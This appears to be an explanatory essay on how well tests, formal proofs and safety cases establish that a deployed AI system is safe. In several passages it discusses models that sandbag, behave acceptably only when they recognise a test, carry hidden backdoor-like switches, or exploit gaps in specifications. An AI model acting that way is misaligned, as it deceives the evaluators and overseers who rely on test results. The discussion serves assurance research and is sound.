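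Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids part of the problem of linking test behaviour to deployment behaviour. If the newer model misbehaves more on a test, and the test exaggerates misbehaviour by the same amount for both models, the newer one is still worse. The comparison can mislead if the two models respond differently to being tested, or if the test includes too many of the situations that the newer model handles badly. But when a wrong release would do much more harm than a delay, a developer can reasonably stop a release on weaker evidence than it would need to approve one.

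OpenAI has also begun to require models to pass tests before its staff can use them. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The long-horizon model had shown that such use could do harm outside the company.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show that testing usually fails, because only the GPT-4o update was a public release that looked good in most of its tests and then went wrong. The long-horizon model failed during limited internal use, and the Hugging Face attack took place during a test. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so nobody knows whether it would have behaved as badly in use as the tests suggested, and its test results can't be counted as a correct prediction or a false alarm.

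To estimate a failure rate, we also need to know how many updates were released. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of them and the other four caused no serious trouble, the failure rate would be 1 in 5. These five were not a random sample of releases, since the April update drew attention by failing. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

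Companies publish long explanations when something goes wrong, but rarely when a release behaves as its tests predicted. Some failures also go unreported, because nobody notices them or the company doesn't disclose them. All four cases come from OpenAI, which may mean that its testing is worse than other companies' or only that it has published more about its failures. Scoring companies by the number of incidents they publish would reward them for disclosing less.

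Some evidence is more favourable to testing. GPT-5.3 Instant's results through the API were close to those from the website when search was off. Hsu and Arnesen's test of warnings made OpenAI's models look worse than they did in real use, so a developer who relied on it would have been too cautious. Neither result shows that tests predict serious harm well, since the first measured multiple-choice accuracy and the second came from a test that matched real behaviour poorly.

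To estimate how often tests fail to predict harm in deployment, researchers would need companies to record a prediction for each kind of harm before every release, then measure that harm the same way once people were using the model. The record would have to include releases where no harm occurred. It would still leave out the models that companies held back, which had the worst test results. A limited trial of some of those models with monitored users could fill part of that gap, but only for harms mild enough to risk.

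## What does a formal proof establish about a deployed system?

Even a complete record of predictions and outcomes would show only how past models behaved on the inputs they received. Formal verification is meant to cover every possible input. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then prove mathematically that the program does it, usually with software that checks each step. If this worked for an AI system, nobody would need to estimate how closely the test inputs resemble the real ones.

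### One bad input in four billion

Here is a short program that returns the size of a whole number, ignoring its sign:

*if x < 0, return −x; otherwise return x*

The specification is that the result is never negative. If *x* is negative, the program returns −*x*, which is positive. Otherwise, it returns *x*, which is zero or more. These two cases cover every whole number, which proves that the result is never negative.

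A tester would run the program on examples instead. If a million random inputs gave no negative results, the rule of three would put the share of bad inputs at no more than about 3 in a million. But a program with a single bad input would almost certainly pass this test, whereas the proof rules out any bad inputs.

On most computers, however, this program does have a bad input. A common format stores whole numbers in 32 bits, covering −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. Negating it usually gives the same negative number back. A million random tests have about 1 chance in 4,300 of including it. The proof is still valid, but it rules out counterexamples only in the arithmetic of ordinary whole numbers, which have no lowest member, and the computer uses different arithmetic.

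An engineer who modelled 32-bit arithmetic correctly would discover the problem when she could not complete the proof. She could then add a condition that *x* is never the lowest number. The theorem would now be true of the real program, but somebody would have to make sure that the rest of the system never supplied that number.

The specification is also weaker than it looks, since a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

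A tester could try all 4.3 billion values of one 32-bit input, which would amount to a proof by cases. Trying every pair of values for two such inputs would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second, so to cover them all, the tester has to reason about them in groups.

A proof that covers every input would also support Q, the claim that a model's acceptable behaviour isn't limited to tests, and it would do so without relying on Q, as the passport did with the twins. The hidden switch in Srivastava's example almost never comes on during testing, but a proof about all inputs has to include the ones that turn it on, even if nobody knows what they are.

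### Five premises and Adams's bound

A theorem about a program doesn't by itself imply that a deployed system is safe. For that conclusion, somebody also has to accept that:

1. the specification rules out the harm that people care about;
2. the model of the environment is accurate, including its assumptions about inputs;
3. the system in use is the one that the engineers verified;
4. the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
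5. the hardware runs the program correctly.

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how doubts about premises add up. He defined the uncertainty of a claim as 1 minus its probability. For any valid argument,

*uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the premises' uncertainties*

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

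If each of the five premises has a probability of 0.98, their uncertainties add up to 0.10, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. The probability that all five premises are true is about 0.904 if they are independent, and 0.98 if they are always true or false together. The system may also be safe even if a premise is false.

If a wrong release would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the probability of safety has to be about 0.9999 to justify release. To guarantee that, five equally uncertain premises would each need a probability of 0.99998. That figure seems hard to defend for the claim that a specification captures every harm that matters. Improving the checker wouldn't help much, because if all five premises start at 0.98, a perfect checker raises the guaranteed minimum only from 0.90 to 0.92.

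### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubted that formal proofs would ever give people much confidence in software. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's long calculations. The Japanese group began to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

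De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because they are so long and tedious that hardly anyone can read them. People would have to accept them "as a pure act of faith" or not at all.

Some readers were delighted. Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that the article had explained why he shouldn't look for such proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also responded with a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the article made some excellent observations but compared sensible engineering done without any verification to an unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters. He admitted that there were quite a few such supporters.

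A better answer to De Millo and colleagues is that people don't have to read each proof if they have good reason to trust the program that checks it. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written for users of a verified kernel (the innermost part of an operating system), the seL4 team relied on a checker called Isabelle/HOL for most of its proof. The checker's designers kept the code that people have to trust as small as possible, and a separate small program can check its proofs again. Many people use the checker for unrelated work, so they have many chances to notice its mistakes. This scrutiny is also a social process, but it applies to the checker instead of each proof.

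De Millo and colleagues argued more convincingly that real programs keep changing and often have complicated specifications. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish how a program would run on an abstract machine, but only experience can show how a physical computer behaves, because it is a causal system. The article drew angry replies from computer scientists, some of whom said nobody in their field had thought otherwise. In 1989, the logician Jon Barwise treated the disagreement as a general question about applied mathematics, where a proof is always about a mathematical model and people need other reasons to think the model fits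 the real system.

Fetzer was right about this limit, and the 32-bit example shows that it can matter in practice. Proofs are still useful because they can remove one large source of error. Testing has a separate role because a test runs the real program on a real machine, so it covers the compiler and the hardware as well as the code.

### Is a computer's proof a priori?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, using a computer to check far more cases than any person could. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the theorem partly through experience, because nobody can survey the whole proof and their confidence depends on evidence that the computer worked properly. If he was right, the theorem isn't known *a priori*, meaning independently of experience, although people had usually thought mathematical theorems were.

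Tyler Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper on computer proofs. He had already argued that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, and that this entitlement doesn't depend on empirical evidence about the speaker. He extended the argument to computers. On his view, a person needs a working machine to get the result, but their justification for believing it need not include facts about the machine.

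This matters less for deployment than for the philosophy of mathematics. Even if Burge is right about the theorem, the claims that the specification captures the harm and that the environment matches its model are still empirical, so a conclusion that depends on them can't be a priori.

### What a Bayesian learns from a proof

The probability calculations in earlier sections can't easily represent what someone learns from a proof. The standard axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, whether or not anybody knows it is true. If a program meets its specification, that follows logically from the program's code and the meaning of the specification. A coherent Bayesian would therefore be certain of it before anyone looked for a proof, and finding one couldn't make her more confident. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

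Real engineers learn from proofs, so they need a less demanding theory of probability. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person's probabilities should have to respect only the logical facts she knows. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed a system in which people can be uncertain whether one claim implies another.

An engineer can treat a proof checker's result as evidence about whether a program meets its specification. Suppose she puts the odds that it does at 9 to 1. If the program meets its specification, her team has an even chance of finding a proof that the checker accepts. If it doesn't, the chance that the checker accepts a faulty proof is 1 in a million. An accepted proof then has a likelihood ratio of 500,000 and raises the odds to 4.5 million to 1. Failing to find a proof only halves the odds, to about 4.5 to 1, because many correct programs are hard to verify.

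The proof's likelihood ratio of 500,000 is far higher than that of any benchmark in the earlier examples, but it applies only to whether the program meets its specification. If the other premises each had a probability of 0.98, they would account for almost all the remaining doubt about whether the system is safe to deploy.

### What seL4's developers assume

The case for verification now rests partly on how verified programs have performed, but *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical.

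seL4's developers list their premises unusually clearly. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct on ARM processors, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory either aren't present or don't misbehave. They have reviewed the unproved parts of the kernel's code by hand. For one part of the proof, about how the kernel's own memory behaves, they tell readers that they have to trust the team to have identified all the necessary conditions.

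The proof in *seL4*, an earlier paper on the kernel, also depended on the assumption that the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the processor, was correct. For some processors, automatic tools now verify the compiler's output, so that assumption is no longer needed.

The developers acknowledge that one of the assumptions is false. Their proof that secrets can't leak relies on a model that is supposed to include every channel through which information can travel. The model includes storage inside the kernel but not timing, although an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. If the developers concluded that no secret could leak by any route, the premise that the model includes every channel would have an uncertainty of 1, and Adams's bound would guarantee nothing. They therefore claim only that secrets don't leak through the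 channels in the model.

seL4's developers also warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't include. Someone who heard only that the kernel was "proved secure" could easily miss this.

### Six CPU-years of trying to break a compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how well a proof holds up in practice. They wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed for a program with only one correct meaning, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

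One of these was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. The researchers found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads and interprets the programmer's code. One made a compiled program give 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instructions. Csmith also triggered a handful of crashes.

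CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development. The researchers also found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rewrites programs to run faster, though they had found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested.

Csmith had found 124 bugs in the middle ends of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. It could clearly find this kind of bug, so its failure to find any in CompCert is good evidence that the proof had made a difference. This result should affect people's confidence in a verified program, although De Millo and colleagues had written that they couldn't see how verification would do so.

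### Sixteen bugs, none in the protocols

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. They stay consistent by following rules called protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

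| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash while the server was replacing a saved copy could destroy data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't forbid carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

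Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, so a partial one could crash the server. Chapar's developers assumed that the network was reliable, but the system sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Another Verdi bug appeared in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the program could run out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

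To show that IronFleet's specification was incomplete, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the system no longer recognised repeated requests. The altered version still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. Both sides agreed on what the proof covered, but a user who expected more could have lost data or received wrong results. Chapar's specification had a simpler bug, in which a programmer had checked the wrong variable, so the condition was always true and the check did nothing.

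The researchers spent over eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which they found to be common even in mature unverified systems. It is therefore impressive that they found none in the three verified systems. But those systems were research prototypes, and we can't infer from the 16 bugs they did find how often verified software fails in use.

Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests for the connections between verified and unverified parts, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One method was to break a program deliberately and check whether it still passed verification. This is like a positive control for a specification, and an AI developer could test a safety specification the same way.

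### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to bring this kind of assurance to AI. They argue that tests can't support strong claims about very capable systems, because the inputs may change and a model may recognise when someone is testing it. Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
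- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Proving that a system is safe requires a world model because most harm is an effect of an output, not a property of the output itself. An engineer needs no world model to prove that a program never prints a certain word, but she would need a model of what people do with advice to prove that the program's advice never injures anyone.

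Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At level 0 there is no explicit world model, and at level 1 it is an uninterpretable simulator learned from data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects. At level 4, the model comes with a proof that it fits the laws of physics. Specifications go from human judges' intuitions at level 1, through handwritten rules for limited properties at level 3, to an account of everything humans might want at level 7.

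They also suggest how to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose that at each step the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε, given that it has been right so far. If somebody proves that the system is safe for *n* steps according to the model, then

*probability of safety in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)^n*

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps but only 0.37 after 10,000. An agent that works alone for days may take many steps. To guarantee a probability of 0.9999 over 10,000 steps, the chance of error at each step would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

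Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal with progress in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but after engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for better theory but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers usually rely on approximate models and generous safety margins.

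### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics have concentrated on the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared proving that a piece of DNA is harmless to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since researchers don't even know what all human DNA does. A proof would also need data about the people it was meant to protect. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes.

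Even a system that has nothing to do with biology is hard to verify if it interacts with people, as most AI products do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Someone will eventually act outside a narrow range, but if the range includes everything a determined attacker might try, it may be impossible to prove any useful system safe.

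Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The benefit is real, as seL4's list of assumptions shows. But other strategies can work with much rougher beliefs. A developer who releases a model to a few hundred users and watches what happens must assume that later users will be similar, but doesn't need a mathematical description of them.

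They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner can observe what happens and change course, whereas a verifier has to account for every relevant possibility in advance. Even if the AI system contained an accurate world model, people might not be able to extract or audit it.

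Applying a proof to a deployed system also assumes that the system in use is the one that was verified. Users who reach a model over the internet can't see which weights or software are running. Even if checking a published proof takes only a computer, as it may, confirming that the proof describes a particular machine requires access to that machine. The proof would therefore mean little to these users without inspections or trustworthy hardware.

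Supporters of verification can answer some of this by setting a more modest goal. Engineers could design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones, starting with the software whose security matters most. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on making AI itself safe.

### Proofs about neural networks

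A neural network with fixed weights is a program, so engineers can sometimes prove things about it. One simple method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of possible outputs, which covers infinitely many inputs in one short calculation. Suppose a unit in a network returns 2*a* − *b*, or 0 if that is negative. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1.

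The ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both return *a*, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the two ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can add up until the calculation proves nothing. More careful methods track how the units are related, but they need much more computing time.

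In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method on networks of 300 units each, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For one network, they proved that it would always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, within the ranges of distance, angle and speed they had specified. This is a real safety property, and they could write it down because the network had only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

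Language models are much larger, and it is also harder to specify exactly what they should do. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers, the type of network used in language models. These transformers had learned only to find the largest number in a short list. The researchers shortened the proofs by using what they had learned about how each network worked internally. More computing power wouldn't be enough to extend this result to a chatbot, because "harmful advice", unlike "the largest number", has no exact definition.

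### Checking the output instead

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check each output before anyone uses it, so they don't require a proof about the network itself. For example, an AI model could write a program together with a proof that the program never reads memory it shouldn't. A small trusted checker would then accept or reject the proof. A program that broke the rule couldn't pass a sound checker, regardless of how large the model was or whether the model behaved differently when tested.

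This is probably the most practical version of the proposal, but it works only where somebody can write the rule. The memory rule concerns a single program. A rule that the program must never trigger an unknown fault in another company's database would require a model of that database and of every other system the program might reach. Nobody knows how to write an adequate rule for a laboratory protocol or for advice to a distressed teenager.

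A capable model may also exploit gaps in a specification that human programmers would not. IronFleet's programmers wrote code to handle repeated requests correctly even though their specification didn't require it, because they knew what the system was for. Training a model only to pass the checker would not reward it for including that code, and the seven-line change shows that the checker would have accepted the software without it. So even if 0.98 is a fair probability that a specification is adequate for software written by people, it may be too high for software written by an AI model.

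## How does an empirical safety case support its conclusion?

A proof can't show that its own specification is adequate, so anyone who gives the specification a 0.98 probability of being adequate needs other reasons for that figure. Engineers in several dangerous industries set out such reasons in a safety case. The Nimrod had a safety case, but it did little to protect the crew. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are meant to maintain one from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning.

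For AI, researchers have mostly begun with the simplest kind of safety case, an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model can't cause a particular harm because it lacks the capability to do so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

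### From a test score to "no unacceptable cyber risk"

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a much more detailed inability argument about cyberattacks. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which claims are statements about the world, evidence supports the most specific claims, and arguments are the steps that connect claims. Some steps use decomposition, which splits a broad claim into parts. Others use substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing, such as a real attack, with a claim about something similar, such as a test that resembles it. Each step also has a side-claim, for instance that the parts cover the whole or that the test is realistic enough.

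In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A developer plans such a case from the top down, but the support runs from the bottom up:

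| Claim | How it is reached | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the apprentice level in the tests | Observation | Nobody made errors in running or scoring them |
| It cannot reach that level on these tasks | Inductive step | The testers brought out its full ability |
| It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level against real infrastructure | Inductive step | The tasks and the apprentice level reflect real attacks |
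| It would not help anyone with conventional cyberattacks | Deductive step with an inductive premise | If it can't enable the easiest attacks, it can't enable the others |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Deductive step, if novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk either | Every attack is either conventional or novel, and the two risks are acceptable together |

The benchmark directly supports only the claim in the top row. Everything below it also needs evidence that the benchmark can't provide.

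A developer can make any of the inductive steps deductive by stating the assumption behind it as a premise, such as "if the model fails these tasks, it can't help a non-expert attack real infrastructure". This makes the doubt easier to find, because it is now about a stated premise, but doesn't reduce it.

To justify the claim that the testers brought out the model's full ability, Goemans and colleagues consider two ways the testers could have failed. They might not have tried hard enough, for example by using poor prompts or withholding useful tools. Or the model might have sandbagged. The claim that it didn't sandbag is the capability version of Q, that the model doesn't perform weakly only under test. Q is one of the premises in this template, so the developer must support it before drawing the conclusion. Using the conclusion as a reason to believe Q would be circular.

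Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting Q with evidence from fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of people or programs completing the tasks. They think it would be very hard for a model to keep hiding an ability through this training, unless its abilities had jumped suddenly. The developer should therefore also check whether the model's abilities follow the trend set by earlier models in the same family. But the examples may suit the model badly, or it may fail to apply what it learns to new tasks. A hostile state might also have better training data than the testers. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. That is harder to assume now because newer models are good at recognising tests, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly in it on purpose.

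To set the apprentice level, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search to help them, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose tasks on which its model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice.

The premise about the easiest attacks looks weaker. It depends on the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for the model, but AI models have uneven abilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the much stronger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. A model could fail at simple attacks and still be useful for a harder one.

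A developer can't list novel attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the case if new risks appear, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures are sensible, but they don't support the template's claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". They could support only the weaker claim that the developer would probably notice such an attack and stop it in time. If the developer has published the model's weights, they don't support even that claim, because other people will have copies that the developer can't monitor or take offline.

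Monitoring also helps with harms that build up slowly. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that safety cases report results over long periods of realistic use, because a model can look safe in each exchange while risk accumulates over many exchanges.

Goemans and colleagues assume some of the side-claims without giving evidence. One of these, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. But they also assume that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model, which could turn out to be false. They acknowledge that completeness is a problem, perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

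### An inability argument from 2026

Anthropic recently used an inability argument to conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The argument's main step is also a substitution, but it goes from another model, Mythos 5.1, to Opus 5.5 rather than from a test to an attack.

The benchmarks support the premise that the two models perform about equally well, but not the claim that a model with the weaknesses of these two can't replace scarce experts. That step is inductive and relies on the judgement of expert red-teamers. The next step, concluding that the model hasn't reached CB-2, is deductive because Anthropic defines CB-2 by the ability to replace scarce experts. The deductive step is the easier of the two, as it is in the cyber template.

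Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, so it doesn't rely on inability alone. The rerouting is part of what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which is that the system can't do the harm with its safeguards in place. A third kind, the trustworthiness argument, is that the model could do the harm but consistently won't. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on control and trustworthiness arguments. A trustworthiness argument depends even more heavily on Q, since a model that behaves well only under test would appear trustworthy.

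### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

A diagram of claims doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to address this, and presented it in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want assessors to judge each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its denial, which a likelihood ratio measures.

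Philosophers have proposed several formulas for this, called confirmation measures. One, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952, is

*support = (a − b) / (a + b)*

where *a* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and *b* its probability if the claim is false. It runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the claim, through 0 to 1, when the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were false.

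In the table of hypothetical models, a model that will behave acceptably in deployment (P) has a 0.95 probability of passing, and a model that won't has a 0.19 probability. The pass therefore supports P with a strength of (0.95 − 0.19)/(0.95 + 0.19), or about 0.67. The probability of passing is about 0.87 if Q is true and 1 if Q is false, so the support for Q is about −0.07, which means the pass counts slightly against Q. An assessor who calculated only the support for P would think the test had gone well and wouldn't know to look elsewhere for evidence about Q.

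The measure depends on the mix of unsafe models, though not on how common safe models are. In the table, openly unsafe models outnumber hidden ones by nine to one. If the two kinds were equally common, an unsafe model would pass with a probability of 0.55 and the support for P would drop to about 0.27. Assessors who use the formula therefore still have to estimate how likely a hidden problem is compared with an open one.

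Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the model helped a novice break into a power company. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if testers found that the model had been given the wrong tools, its low score would no longer be evidence that it was incapable, though it might still be incapable.

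Under Assurance 2.0, assessors first build the positive argument, then look for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine it, and finally decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation some engineers use, in which 9|10 means that they have resolved nine of the ten defeaters they identified. The count is simple and shows how much is unfinished, but it treats all defeaters alike. If the unresolved one is that the model may have sandbagged, a case at 9|10 may have hardly any support left. A team can also improve its count by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

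### What 95% confidence requires

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and they set the limit on acceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. But they suggest that other researchers try attaching probabilities to the claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small part of the cyber template, using Assurance 2.0.

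They combined the probabilities in two ways. The "sum of doubts" method adds the uncertainties of the components, as in Adams's bound, and the "product" method multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. The fragment had seven components, so by either method, 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each.

A full case would have many more components. With 40, reaching the same 95% would require about 99.9% confidence in each. If a wrong release would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, so that the developer needed 99.99% confidence in the conclusion, even the seven components would each need about 99.9986%. It is hard to imagine how anyone could justify that much confidence that a set of exercises represents real attacks. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be especially hard to reach for components that involve judgements about the future.

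Their result applies to arguments that work only if every component is true. They point out that several different arguments for the same claim might support it better. A developer could also make a weaker claim. It could argue that the chance of cyber harm above a stated number of lives or dollars is no more than, say, 1%, rather than that the model poses no cyber risk. The developer could be more confident of this claim, but people would still have to decide whether a 1% chance was acceptable.

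Someone also has to estimate the probabilities for the individual components. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates and then reconsider them after seeing one another's reasoning. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent, but the estimates could still be inaccurate. Language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among experts with different backgrounds.

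Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to obtain, but thought that trying to obtain them improved the safety case. Part of the benefit is knowing what to work on. They suggest that developers decide which defeater to investigate next by considering how likely it is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much effort it would take to settle.

### When more good news lowers confidence

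Suppose two pieces of evidence each favour safety by 9 to 1. If they fail for unrelated reasons, together they favour it by 81 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would be 90% confident after the first and nearly 99% confident after both. This is why engineers like safety cases with several "legs", each supporting the same conclusion in a different way.

In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright examined a simplified case with two legs, one based on testing a program and the other on verifying it. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. But they also found that a second leg could fully support the claim and still leave the assessor less confident than she was with the first leg alone.

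A shared grader can produce the effect. Suppose half of all comparable models are safe, and a developer uses the same AI grader to score two tests. There is a 10% chance that the grader is faulty and passes every model. If the grader works, a safe model passes the first test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. The second test is stricter, so a safe model passes only 10% of the time and an unsafe one 2% of the time.

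| Result | Passes among 1,000 safe models | Passes among 1,000 unsafe models | Probability that a passing model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first test | 910 | 145 | 86% |
| Passes the second test | 190 | 118 | 62% |
| Passes both tests | 181 | 101 | 64% |

Either pass alone raises the probability of safety above the initial 50%. But a developer who is 86% confident of safety after the first pass should become less confident after the second. Hardly any model passes the strict test unless the grader is faulty, so the second pass raises the probability of a faulty grader from 19% to 71%. This makes the first pass much weaker evidence of safety.

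Littlewood and Wright didn't claim to know how often this happens in real assessments. Given their example, an obvious precaution is to run a positive control through the same grader. Using different graders for the two tests would also help, as long as they didn't share the fault.

The model itself can make different tests less independent. Kaur considers a model that recognises when it is being tested and adopts a single policy for how to behave. A benchmark, a red-team exercise and an interview would all reveal that policy, and together they couldn't provide more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does. Ten such results would make a safety case more impressive than a single result would, but they might not make it stronger.

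### Two objections to safety cases

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a method typically presented an example where it gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible ones. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

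Averaging the confidence in an argument's seven necessary components would give 86% if six were certain and the seventh was known to be false, even though the argument would have failed. The two methods that Barrett and colleagues used would both give zero in this case, but they still depend on probabilities that somebody had to estimate.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree with the objection. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. But a developer still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for release, with or without a stated probability. The numbers seem more useful for exposing a weak case than for approving a strong one, since a calculated 99.99% would deserve much more suspicion than a low result. For example, if nobody can defend more than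 98% confidence in any of seven necessary components, the sum-of-doubts method guarantees only 86% confidence in the conclusion, which is clearly too little when the possible harm is an epidemic.

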